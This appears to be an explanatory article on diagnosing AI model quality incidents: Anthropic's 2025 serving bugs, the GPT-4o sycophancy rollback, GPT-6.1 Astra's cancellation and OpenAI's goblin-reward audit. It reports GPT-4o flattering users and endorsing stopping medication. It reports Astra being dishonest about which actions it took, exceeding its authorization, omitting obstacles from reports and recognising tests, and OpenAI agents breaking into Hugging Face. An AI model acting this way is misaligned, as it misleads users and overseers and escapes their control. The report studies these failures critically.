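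Extra precision causes trouble when one step uses it and the next doesn't. In a simplified version of the fault, the two leading tokens have raw scores of 20.03 and 20.05. In this range bf16 can store 20.0 and 20.125 but nothing in between, so both scores become 20.0, while fp32 keeps them distinct. One operation finds the highest score in fp32 and gets 20.05. The next looks for the token with that score in a bf16 copy of the list, where both tokens have a score of 20.0. The search fails and the best token drops out, even though each operation is correct by itself.

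The mismatch caused the harm because it could remove the most likely token altogether. Rounding alone would have done very little damage. At a temperature of 1, a token with a score of 20.05 is only about 2% more likely than one with 20.03, and either would be a fine choice.

#### The rewrite of August 2025

By August 2025 Anthropic's engineers had traced the December problem to the compiler setting. They concluded that the compiler was behaving as intended, so the sampling code had to change. A change merged on 11 August included a short program that reproduced the mismatch. The engineers then rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and treat tokens near the top-p threshold more accurately. Believing they had fixed the root cause, they removed the workaround.

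Anthropic dates the deployment of this rewrite to 25 August in its summary of the bug, but to 26 August in its detailed explanation. The later date is more likely, because the postmortem's timeline places the two new bugs in deployments on 25 and 26 August, and the corruption bug began on the 25th, which leaves the 26th for this bug. The status notice of 9 September also dates this bug from 26 August.

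The rewrite fixed the mismatch, but the old workaround had also been hiding a second defect, in an operation called approximate top-k. Without the workaround, that defect began to affect users.

#### The error in approximate top-k

Approximate top-k finds most of the highest values in a long list without sorting the whole list. Chern, Hechtman and colleagues designed the method at Google for searching large databases (*TPU-KNN*, 2022). It divides the list into L bins and keeps only the highest value in each. It can then sort those values exactly. The method misses a high value only if a higher one is in the same bin.

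If the high values fall into bins at random, the expected share of the true top K that the method finds is

((L − 1) / L)^(K − 1).

A programmer chooses the share, and the software calculates the number of bins. In JAX, a Google programming library that offers the operation, the default target is 95%. For example, finding the top 40 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 with that target takes about 780 bins, each holding about 128 tokens. The 40th-best token then has nearly a 5% chance of sharing a bin with a better one and being dropped. For the second-best token, the chance is about one in 780.

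The best token can't disappear in this way, because no other token in its bin has a higher score. If two tokens tie for the highest score and share a bin, one is dropped, but the other is just as good. The method therefore loses accuracy only among less probable tokens, where it hardly matters, and Anthropic had accepted it on that basis. An engineer who sees a token with clearly the highest score disappear can rule out ordinary approximation error and conclude that the program must be doing something its designers didn't intend.

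On Anthropic's TPUs, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The postmortem attributes this to a latent compiler bug. Whether the errors appeared also depended on apparently irrelevant details, such as which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

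Losing the most probable continuation makes little difference when several are about equally good, as with synonyms in ordinary prose. But when only one is right, as with a digit, a variable name or the capital of France, the server has to choose a wrong one. A fault like this could make Claude noticeably worse at arithmetic and programming while leaving most sentences fluent.

#### Which models had it

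Anthropic first saw the top-k bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on 4 September. Engineers later noticed that complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, and rolled back the code for that model on 12 September.

The evidence that the bug affected Sonnet 4 is weaker. In its notice of 9 September, Anthropic listed both Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 as affected between 26 August and 5 September. Eight days later it wrote only that the bug might have affected some Sonnet 4 requests. Its engineers had investigated extensively and never reproduced the bug on that model, but they rolled back the code as a precaution.

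Sonnet 4 also had the routing bug throughout that period and the corruption bug for most of it, and either could have produced the bad answers that users reported. An improvement after the rollback wouldn't have shown that the third bug was the cause, because Anthropic began deploying the routing fix at about the same time, on 4 September. Rolling back the code was sensible even without a diagnosis, since removing a suspect change takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether Sonnet 4 ever had the third bug.

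### What pointed to the serving stack

Anthropic had little reason to suspect a training change, because it had promised not to change a released model's weights. Even if it had broken that promise, new weights would be a poor explanation for several findings in the postmortem.

The same models behaved differently on different services. The corruption and top-k bugs never affected Bedrock or Vertex AI, and the routing bug was rare there. This suggests a serving fault, because new weights would have changed Claude's behaviour wherever they ran. It is not conclusive, since a company could in principle install new weights only on its own servers. But the corruption bug also affected three models on the same day, and the top-k bug affected Haiku 3.5 and probably Opus 3, which differ in size and age. Each model has its own weights, so a training explanation would require several bad updates at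 once, all confined to one company's servers. A single defect in shared code is a much simpler explanation.

The most direct evidence concerns the top-k bug. Anthropic's engineers wrote a small program that reproduced the error and sent it to the Google engineers who had developed the operation. The same code gave correct results on CPUs, the processors that run ordinary computers. The operation finds the largest numbers in a list, which has one right answer apart from ties, however the model was trained. Since the code found that answer on a CPU and missed it on another kind of chip, the fault must be in the other chip or in the software that translates code for it.

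The bug's dependence on batch size supports the same conclusion. Ordinary rounding also makes outputs vary slightly with batch size, so a small difference would have been weak evidence. But the bug produced completely wrong lists of the most probable tokens, which rounding can't do.

Timing was less useful. Each bug began with a change to Anthropic's systems, and complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change. But two other deployments had gone out three or four days earlier, and the routing bug had been active since the start of the month. Judging by the dates alone, any of these changes could have caused the jump.

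Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, showed how misleading timing can be in *Can Claude Fix Itself*, a talk at the QCon London conference in 2026. In the incidents Palcuie described, requests roughly double when errors appear. Claude, which Palcuie uses to help investigate faults, repeatedly concluded that demand had overloaded the servers. In fact, the servers had lost a cache of intermediate results for text they had already processed and had to redo that work, so the extra load was a consequence of the fault. Palcuie treats changes that coincide with an incident as possible causes to investigate, and recommends rolling one back, where that is easy, to see whether the errors fall.

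A rollback is a better test than a coincidence of dates because engineers change something and watch what happens. The published evidence for the corruption bug is a rollback, a brief description and the pattern across models and services. This makes a serving fault very likely, but outsiders can't check the mechanism. Engineers could count the requests that the routing bug sent to the wrong servers, so there is little doubt about what happened, though the reason for the poor answers remains unpublished. The top-k bug is the only one for which Anthropic published both a mechanism and a test that distinguishes a fault in the code from a fault in the chip.

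### Why the diagnosis took weeks

The routing bug lasted 30 days before Anthropic began to deploy a fix. The corruption bug lasted less than three days on Opus 4.1 but about eight on Sonnet 4. The top-k bug lasted nine or ten days on Haiku 3.5 and probably more than two weeks on Opus 3. Anthropic's usual release process didn't catch the bugs in time. Before releasing a change, the company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, measures performance and checks some outputs by hand, then deploys the change to a small "canary" group before everyone else gets it.

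Benchmarks did not show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark usually scores the final result. If a programming assistant writes a syntax error, runs the code and fixes the error, it passes the test, but a user would have seen the mistake and waited longer. Faults in a small share of requests also barely change an average score.

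One change Anthropic promised was to run its evaluations continuously on the "true production systems", to catch errors like the one in load balancing. Its earlier tests probably bypassed the router that handled users' messages. Tests like that can't detect a router choosing the wrong server, though they can show that the model works on the right one.

Anthropic does not explain how the bugs got past the canary groups, but the symptoms suggest some reasons. A canary release works well for crashes and delays, which a computer can count, but a slightly worse answer looks like any other answer. The load-balancing change did damage only because it increased the traffic affected by an older mistake. The top-k bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, which a small trial may not have produced.

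Anthropic's internal privacy rules slowed the investigation once complaints arrived. The rules limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers looking for the bug often could not read the conversations that contained the evidence. Most users would probably want to keep these rules despite the delay. The limits also made voluntary reports more valuable, and Anthropic credits examples from users with helping it to isolate the faults.

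Those reports were confusing because the bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different services, so together they looked like random deterioration with no single cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledging that the company had also had capacity and reliability problems for much of July and August. Those problems must have annoyed some users too. Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to match them with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately think of the load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

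#### Could ordinary software tests have found the bugs?

Mike Hearn, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that run one part of a program on known inputs and compare the result with the right answer. He pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its output, and that the company planned to rely on more evaluations of the whole model.

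The criticism is strong for the routing bug because a router is ordinary software, and a test could have checked that short requests went to short-context servers. A benchmark run on the complete model would reveal such a mistake only indirectly, if it spoiled enough answers to change the score.

It is less decisive for the top-k bug. A unit test could compare approximate top-k with an exact sort at many batch sizes and fail whenever the top value was missing. A small program reproduced the error, which suggests that such a test was possible. But the error also depended on the surrounding operations, since a compiler may translate the same line of code differently depending on the code around it. A test of top-k alone could therefore have passed while the full sampling code failed. Anthropic would have needed to test the code as compiled for production, on TPUs, in the configurations it used.

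Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether this flexibility was worth slower development and the harm to customers. The variety created more places for bugs to appear, but it also gave investigators working copies of the same models on other servers for comparison.

### What Anthropic changed

By the time the postmortem appeared, Anthropic had replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, after finding that the exact version was no longer as slow as before. It also standardised some additional operations on fp32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The corrected code could include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, so the company warned that a few customers might need to adjust their top-p setting. It was still working with Google's engineers on the compiler bug.

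The company had also developed evaluations that were better at telling a working serving system from a broken one. It promised to run quality checks continuously in production and to build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

Some evidence points to progress since then, but all of it comes from Anthropic. Palcuie described a hand-curated record of important changes across the company, which Claude can search for what happened around the start of an incident. This addresses the problem engineers had in August 2025, when they could not connect complaints with deployments, although Palcuie did not present it as a response to that incident.

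In April 2026 Anthropic reported on new complaints, this time about Claude Code, and wrote that it had been able to "immediately confirm" that its API and serving systems were unaffected. In 2025 it had taken weeks to reach a conclusion about the same systems. The faster answer suggests that it had better checks by 2026, but the company did not describe them, and a serving fault may have been easier to rule out because the API was working normally. The faults were in Claude Code's settings, instructions and handling of conversation history. Anthropic again had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

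## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Its replies were fluent, and users who tried it before release had seemed to like it, whereas users disliked the stray characters and weak answers that Claude's serving bugs produced that summer. OpenAI's two reports on the update give strong evidence that the flattery came from a newly trained model, but much less evidence about which part of the training caused it.

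### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it made no special announcement. Its staff spent the next two days watching usage and feedback, while users posted screenshots of extravagant praise. One user asked about a deliberately absurd plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. The BBC reported that another user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the decision.

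Replies like the one about medication explain why OpenAI came to treat the flattery as a safety problem. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the shorter of OpenAI's two reports, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). Many had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI admitted had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

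On Sunday 27 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the last couple of GPT-4o updates had made the model's personality too sycophantic. Late that night OpenAI revised the system prompt, which was quick because it required no new model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

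OpenAI recognised its problem within two days of completing the release, whereas Anthropic took weeks to diagnose Claude's bugs later that year. OpenAI's task was easier because the update reached everyone who used ChatGPT's default model, so users saw the same behaviour, and engineers had one obvious recent change to suspect. Anthropic's engineers had neither advantage because they were dealing with three overlapping bugs.

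### OpenAI's account of the training

In its first report, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explains the mistake only in general terms. A user who enjoys praise for a business plan may rate the reply highly, and that rating won't reflect any regret they feel later if they lose money.

The second report, of 2 May, is more specific. OpenAI usually develops many small changes to its training process, tests them separately and then combines them in one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (information from a person's earlier conversations) and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

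One of the changes was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The buttons provide useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to reward answers that agree with them, as experiments on training with user feedback have shown. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

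Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the training system scores two answers to a user with a bad business plan, one frank and one flattering. The primary signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal gives the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. A third signal, for up-to-date facts, gives both 0.7. The total score is a weighted average of whichever signals are in use.

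| Weight of each signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary 70%, thumbs 30% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Primary 70%, up-to-date facts 30% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Primary 40%, thumbs 30%, up-to-date facts 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The frank answer scores higher than the flattering one when the developer adds either new signal alone, but slightly lower when both are present. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, even a small difference in score can push a model towards flattery. The signal for up-to-date facts contributes only by taking weight away from the primary signal. In a case like this, a developer could test every change separately, find no problem and still release a sycophantic model.

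OpenAI has not published the real weights or explained what its primary signal measures. It is also unclear how much of user feedback's influence was new. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the thumbs data in this way before, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years. In its first report, OpenAI described such feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. If some of that training came before April, the thumbs signal strengthened an existing push towards answers that people like.

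OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. These memories reach the model through the prompt, not the weights, so some of the most flattering replies may have depended on both the new weights and what ChatGPT had stored about the user.

### Why a newly trained model is the likely cause

The best evidence that the new model caused the flattery is the order of events. Complaints rose after users got the updated version and fell after OpenAI restored the previous one. Coincidence is a much poorer explanation for both changes than for the rise alone. The fall also counts against gradual causes, such as users becoming less tolerant of praise.

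A serving fault could follow the same schedule if OpenAI had released and withdrawn faulty code along with the model. But it would have to make replies consistently more agreeable while the replies stayed fluent and the model still did well on OpenAI's standard tests. There is no reason to expect errors in arithmetic or sampling to favour praise over criticism, whereas a reward based on users' approval can do so. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had also noticed before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, which makes a fault introduced during the public rollout less likely.

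OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy from before the update, during it or after the rollback, so the claim that the restored version was more balanced depends on the company's judgement and users' impressions. That version wasn't free of sycophancy either, and the April release probably strengthened a tendency that earlier training had produced. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and Altman blamed more than one update in his post.

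#### What the prompt change showed

OpenAI wrote that its revised system prompt mitigated much of the harm, but it gave no figures and had little time to measure the effect. It released the new prompt late on Sunday and began rolling back the model on Monday, after which a growing share of users had a different model as well as a different prompt.

Even so, the new prompt's partial success shows that the flattery depended to some degree on instructions, since the updated model could still give franker replies when told to. That result doesn't show that the old prompt caused the flattery, because an instruction can also suppress a trained habit.

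The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote on X that the company had launched the update with a system message that affected the model's behaviour in unintended ways. Willison compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the fix. The earlier copy told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the later one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. An instruction to match a user's tone could plausibly make a model echo their enthusiasm or anger.

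OpenAI could separate the effects of the new weights and the prompt by running both versions of the model with both prompts. The updated model flattered people with the launch prompt and, by OpenAI's account, did so less with the revised one. The most informative missing result is how the previous model behaves with the launch prompt. If it answered normally, the prompt alone was not enough to cause the flattery. If it flattered people just as much, the prompt was enough, and there would be much less reason to blame the new weights.

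OpenAI has not published that comparison, but its next steps suggest that it considered the prompt change insufficient. It replaced the whole model after the new prompt had already reduced the problem, and its second report attributed the problem to changes in training. Its engineers could compare the versions privately, so their decision is some evidence that the new prompt was not enough.

#### Why the responsible ingredient is unknown

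OpenAI was much more tentative about how the training caused the flattery than about the model being at fault. It wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely" to have amplified the shift. It published no experiment in which it retrained the model without one of the changes.

Such an experiment would be expensive but straightforward. OpenAI named three changes, which give eight possible combinations, from none of them to all three. Engineers could train a model for each combination and measure how often it flattered people. But there were other changes too, and each one doubles the number of combinations, so the engineers would probably remove one change at a time from the full set instead.

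Even a complete experiment might not identify a single cause. In the example with invented numbers, removing either the thumbs signal or the signal for up-to-date facts makes the frank answer win again, so the flattery depends on both. Blaming the thumbs-up data alone would be misleading, although the thumbs signal is the only one of the two that rewards flattery.

The thumbs signal might also have been enough to cause the sycophancy by itself. OpenAI concluded that the changes caused trouble in combination partly because each had looked beneficial alone. But it had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, so a change could have made the model much more sycophantic and still passed its individual tests. If OpenAI kept the models from those tests, it could check this fairly easily by running the sycophancy evaluations it has developed since.

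Willison likened the second report to a good outage postmortem, but for a "personality bug". The comparison is fair in that OpenAI was frank about its decisions and gave a plausible mechanism. Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 went further for one of its bugs, a sorting error, by describing a small program that reproduced it. OpenAI's report has no equivalent, though a training run on a large model is much harder to reproduce.

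### Why the launch checks missed it

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, using methods that included offline evaluations and A/B tests. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of questions. In an A/B test, the company gives the new model to a small group of real users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
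| Expert hands-on testing | How the model feels to experienced designers | Some found it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harmful requests from malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related subjects, including emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process. The safety evaluations that could stop a release focused on people who set out to misuse the model, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them.

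A deeper flaw in the A/B test was that it used thumbs ratings as a measure of success, when they were also part of the new training reward. If the reward taught the model to win approval with flattery, the flattery would also raise its test score. The test could therefore show that training had made the model more pleasing to users, but not whether that was an improvement.

A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would have measured users' preference more precisely without measuring whether the model's advice was sound. Suppose 55% of users prefer the flattering model in side-by-side comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the result would typically vary by about 1.6 percentage points through chance, which already makes it very unlikely that users are evenly divided. With 100,000, the chance variation falls to about 0.16 points, and the company would only be more certain that users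 preferred the new model.

The expert testers gave the only warning. Some were mainly concerned about changes in tone and style, and OpenAI wrote that none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to withhold a model with good scores because of a few people's subjective impressions. It released the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

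A New York Times report, summarised by The Decoder, is less favourable to the company. According to the report, an internal team explicitly warned about sycophancy in a planned update, but managers overrode the warning because they prioritised engagement. The share of users who returned each day or week had reportedly become the decisive measure of success. The description fits the April update, and it conflicts with the impression OpenAI gave that nobody had named the problem. Both accounts could be literally true if the warning came from outside the hands-on testing that OpenAI described. In either case, people inside the company had noticed a problem that its measurements missed, and the company relied on the measurements.

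#### When users like the fault

Claude's serving bugs also got past Anthropic's tests, but mainly because their effects were too small to show up in average scores. More data or a finer breakdown by server could have exposed them. Users' ratings also correctly reflected the problem, because people dislike a programming assistant that makes syntax errors.

OpenAI misread a strong signal from its users, whose approval was real but rose as the quality of the model's advice fell. To detect the problem, the company needed a measure that didn't depend on approval, such as the share of bad business plans that the model criticised. A developer can write such a test only after deciding what a good answer looks like. OpenAI had done so in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not turned that rule into a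 launch test.

The model did well with test users but provoked complaints within days of its release. An A/B test averages many individual reactions, and someone who sees one flattering answer may be pleased. People who see many screenshots with the same praise for good and terrible ideas learn that the praise means nothing. The release also reached far more people than the test had. If only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users had disliked the new manner, that would have been about five million people, enough to fill social media with complaints even if most users were content.

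### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

OpenAI promised to formally treat deception, hallucination (confidently stating things that are false), reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Its evaluations of deception and hallucination had previously been used mostly to track progress and had not directly prevented a launch. The company said it would now act on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B test results looked good.

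OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try new models earlier. It said future update announcements would describe known limitations, even for changes it considered small. These announcements should help outsiders diagnose problems, because a user who notices a new behavior can at least check whether the model changed that week.

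#### GPT-4o's retirement and the lawsuits

GPT-4o stayed in service after the rollback, and its agreeable manner remained popular and controversial. OpenAI removed it when introducing GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model permanently, and said that some users had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, quotes OpenAI as saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

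GPT-4o's last day in ChatGPT was 13 February 2026. OpenAI publicly cited low use. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report, cites people briefed on the decision, who said OpenAI officials had told internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. One user credited GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt and called its removal "evil". A researcher who analysed posts from the campaign to keep the model found that about 27% expressed a clear emotional attachment to it.

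By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or had mental breakdowns. In at least one case, the user had killed someone else. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) counted at least 18 related suits in the California proceeding by June. The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o validated delusions and suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI put engagement before safety.

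These suits are poor evidence about the April update, which was in general use for less than a week. Alice Carrier, whose mother sued in June 2026, died on 2 July 2025, two months after the rollback. The complaint also counts conversations from January 2024 onwards, four months before OpenAI released any version of GPT-4o. According to another suit, Austin Gordon returned to GPT-4o after OpenAI restored it in August 2025 and later killed himself. The courts will have to decide what role the model played. But if the plaintiffs are right, the version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also dangerously agreeable, and the rollback removed only the most obvious part of an older problem.

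### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a release because of a model's behaviour. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October for use in ChatGPT and Codex. The model completed difficult tasks without human help more capably than its predecessors, but it did worse than the model before it in two areas of testing. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, another Wall Street Journal report, describes them:

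- Deception had increased. The model was not always honest with users about which actions it had or hadn't taken.
- The model more often exceeded its authorization. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the decision in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" or in how it reported its work to users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on its website in November, gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

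Jain also described a trade-off. OpenAI wants its models to keep working when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what the company calls laziness. But a model that learns to persist may also persist when it should stop and ask. Similarly, the April 2025 update combined a change that users appreciated with a habit that harmed them. But in 2026 OpenAI had tests for the harmful habit and acted on the results before the public had the model. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, called Astra a faulty product that the company, to its credit, didn't ship.

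The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise about sycophancy, but the promise does not fully explain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its requirements for training and releasing models. It was also publicly calling for slower development at the time. Even without the promise, releasing a model known to exceed its authorization would have been hard to defend in these circumstances.

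As in 2025, OpenAI could identify the model as the problem before it knew what in the training had caused it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate the root cause, keep the same base model and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. The plan depends on further post-training being able to correct the fault. OpenAI doesn't need to know where the fault came from to try this, because new rewards can counteract a habit whether it began in the base model or came from earlier rewards.

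OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Honesty about its own work was still a weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which compares the model with GPT-6 Astra, the last released version. The two performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what it had done. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Good pre-launch results are weaker evidence about a model that can recognise tests, because it may behave differently with real users.

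## How OpenAI traced the goblin habit to a training reward

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, is the fullest public account of how a developer traced a trained quirk to its source. In it, the company named one reward and described the measurements that led to it. OpenAI's earlier reports on sycophancy had only listed changes that "may have played a part", and it has published nothing comparable to the goblin report on the gambling slogans.

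### Counting the words

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI staff checked its replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

OpenAI has not published how common the words were to begin with. If one reply in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin, the rate would have risen to just under three in 10,000, and few users would have noticed. The company did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

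A rise after a release suggests that the release caused it, but words also become fashionable for reasons outside the company. OpenAI concedes that the habit may also be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, reports that a ChatGPT conversation from 27 March 2025, probably with GPT-4o, contained "goblin".

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and users noticed it before OpenAI explained it. In March 2026, the user pants2 posted *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* on Hacker News. One commenter replied that phrases like "gremlins in the machine" convey a lot in a few words, which makes them useful to a model that explains things. That could explain why a model uses such words at all, but not why newer versions used them more.

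### The Nerdy personality

OpenAI next compared groups of users. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, which added instructions to the system prompt. The instructions for "Nerdy" were to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

Suppose ChatGPT writes 100,000 responses that contain 300 goblin mentions in all. (The totals are invented, but the shares are OpenAI's.)

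| Personality | Responses | Goblin mentions | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 200 | 80 |
| All others | 97,500 | 100 | about 1 |
| Total | 100,000 | 300 | 3 |

The Nerdy share of mentions is about 27 times its share of responses (66.7 / 2.5). That compares Nerdy with an average that includes Nerdy itself. Compared with all the other responses, its rate is about 78 times as high:

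(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

OpenAI reasoned that an internet fashion would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but the figures did not show whether the prompt or the training was responsible. The Nerdy prompt asks for whimsy, and a model with no special training might respond with goblins. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games. Or training under the Nerdy prompt could have taught the model the habit. Any of these would put most of the goblins in the same 2.5% of responses. OpenAI suspected the training because goblins seemed to become more common with each new model.

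### The reward audit

OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to examine answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers containing neither. Comparing answers to the same task matters because answers on some topics, such as Tolkien, mention goblins more often than others, whatever the reward.

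The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words.

OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If the reward had no bias towards those words and each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more of the 21 would favour them about 1.3% of the time. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, because the traffic figures had already pointed to the Nerdy personality and the reward that stood out was that personality's own. The result would be weak evidence if OpenAI had searched through dozens of rewards for anything odd, since one of them might well look suspicious by chance.

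The audit doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. Answers containing it are probably playful in other ways, which may have earned the higher reward. Engineers could check by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions, but OpenAI reports no such test. The difference may not matter much for the model's behaviour, because reinforcement learning tends to make the contents of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't contribute to the score.

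### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not explain the goblins in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

This step separated the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. Each series of samples used the Nerdy prompt either throughout or not at all, while the model's weights changed. If the prompt alone had been responsible, the rate would have been high with it and low without it, but neither rate would have risen during training.

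If the rates in both conditions rise by the same proportion, a large gap remains between them. If both tripled, for example, the Nerdy rate might go from 27 to 80 mentions per 1,000 responses and the other rate from about 0.3 to 1. A general change in the weights would produce roughly this pattern. At a temperature of 1, adding d to the raw score of an unlikely token multiplies its probability by about exp(d), however unlikely it was before. An increase of 1.1 therefore roughly triples the chance of a rare word under either prompt.

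OpenAI has not published a comparison of two training runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward. Several rewards act during training, and both rates would also have risen together if something other than the Nerdy reward had made goblins more likely everywhere. The audit makes this less plausible, but only such a comparison could rule it out. OpenAI also hasn't released the training samples, the reward or the raw counts, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own summary of the evidence.

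#### An outside test of the transfer

Habits a model learns under one prompt don't always spread to other prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used example answers rather than rewards to train small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested the models under others. One of their prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

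In one experiment, they trained a model with a persona prompt, with no system prompt, or with no system prompt and then with a persona prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned goblins.

| Training | Tested with the persona prompt | Tested with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

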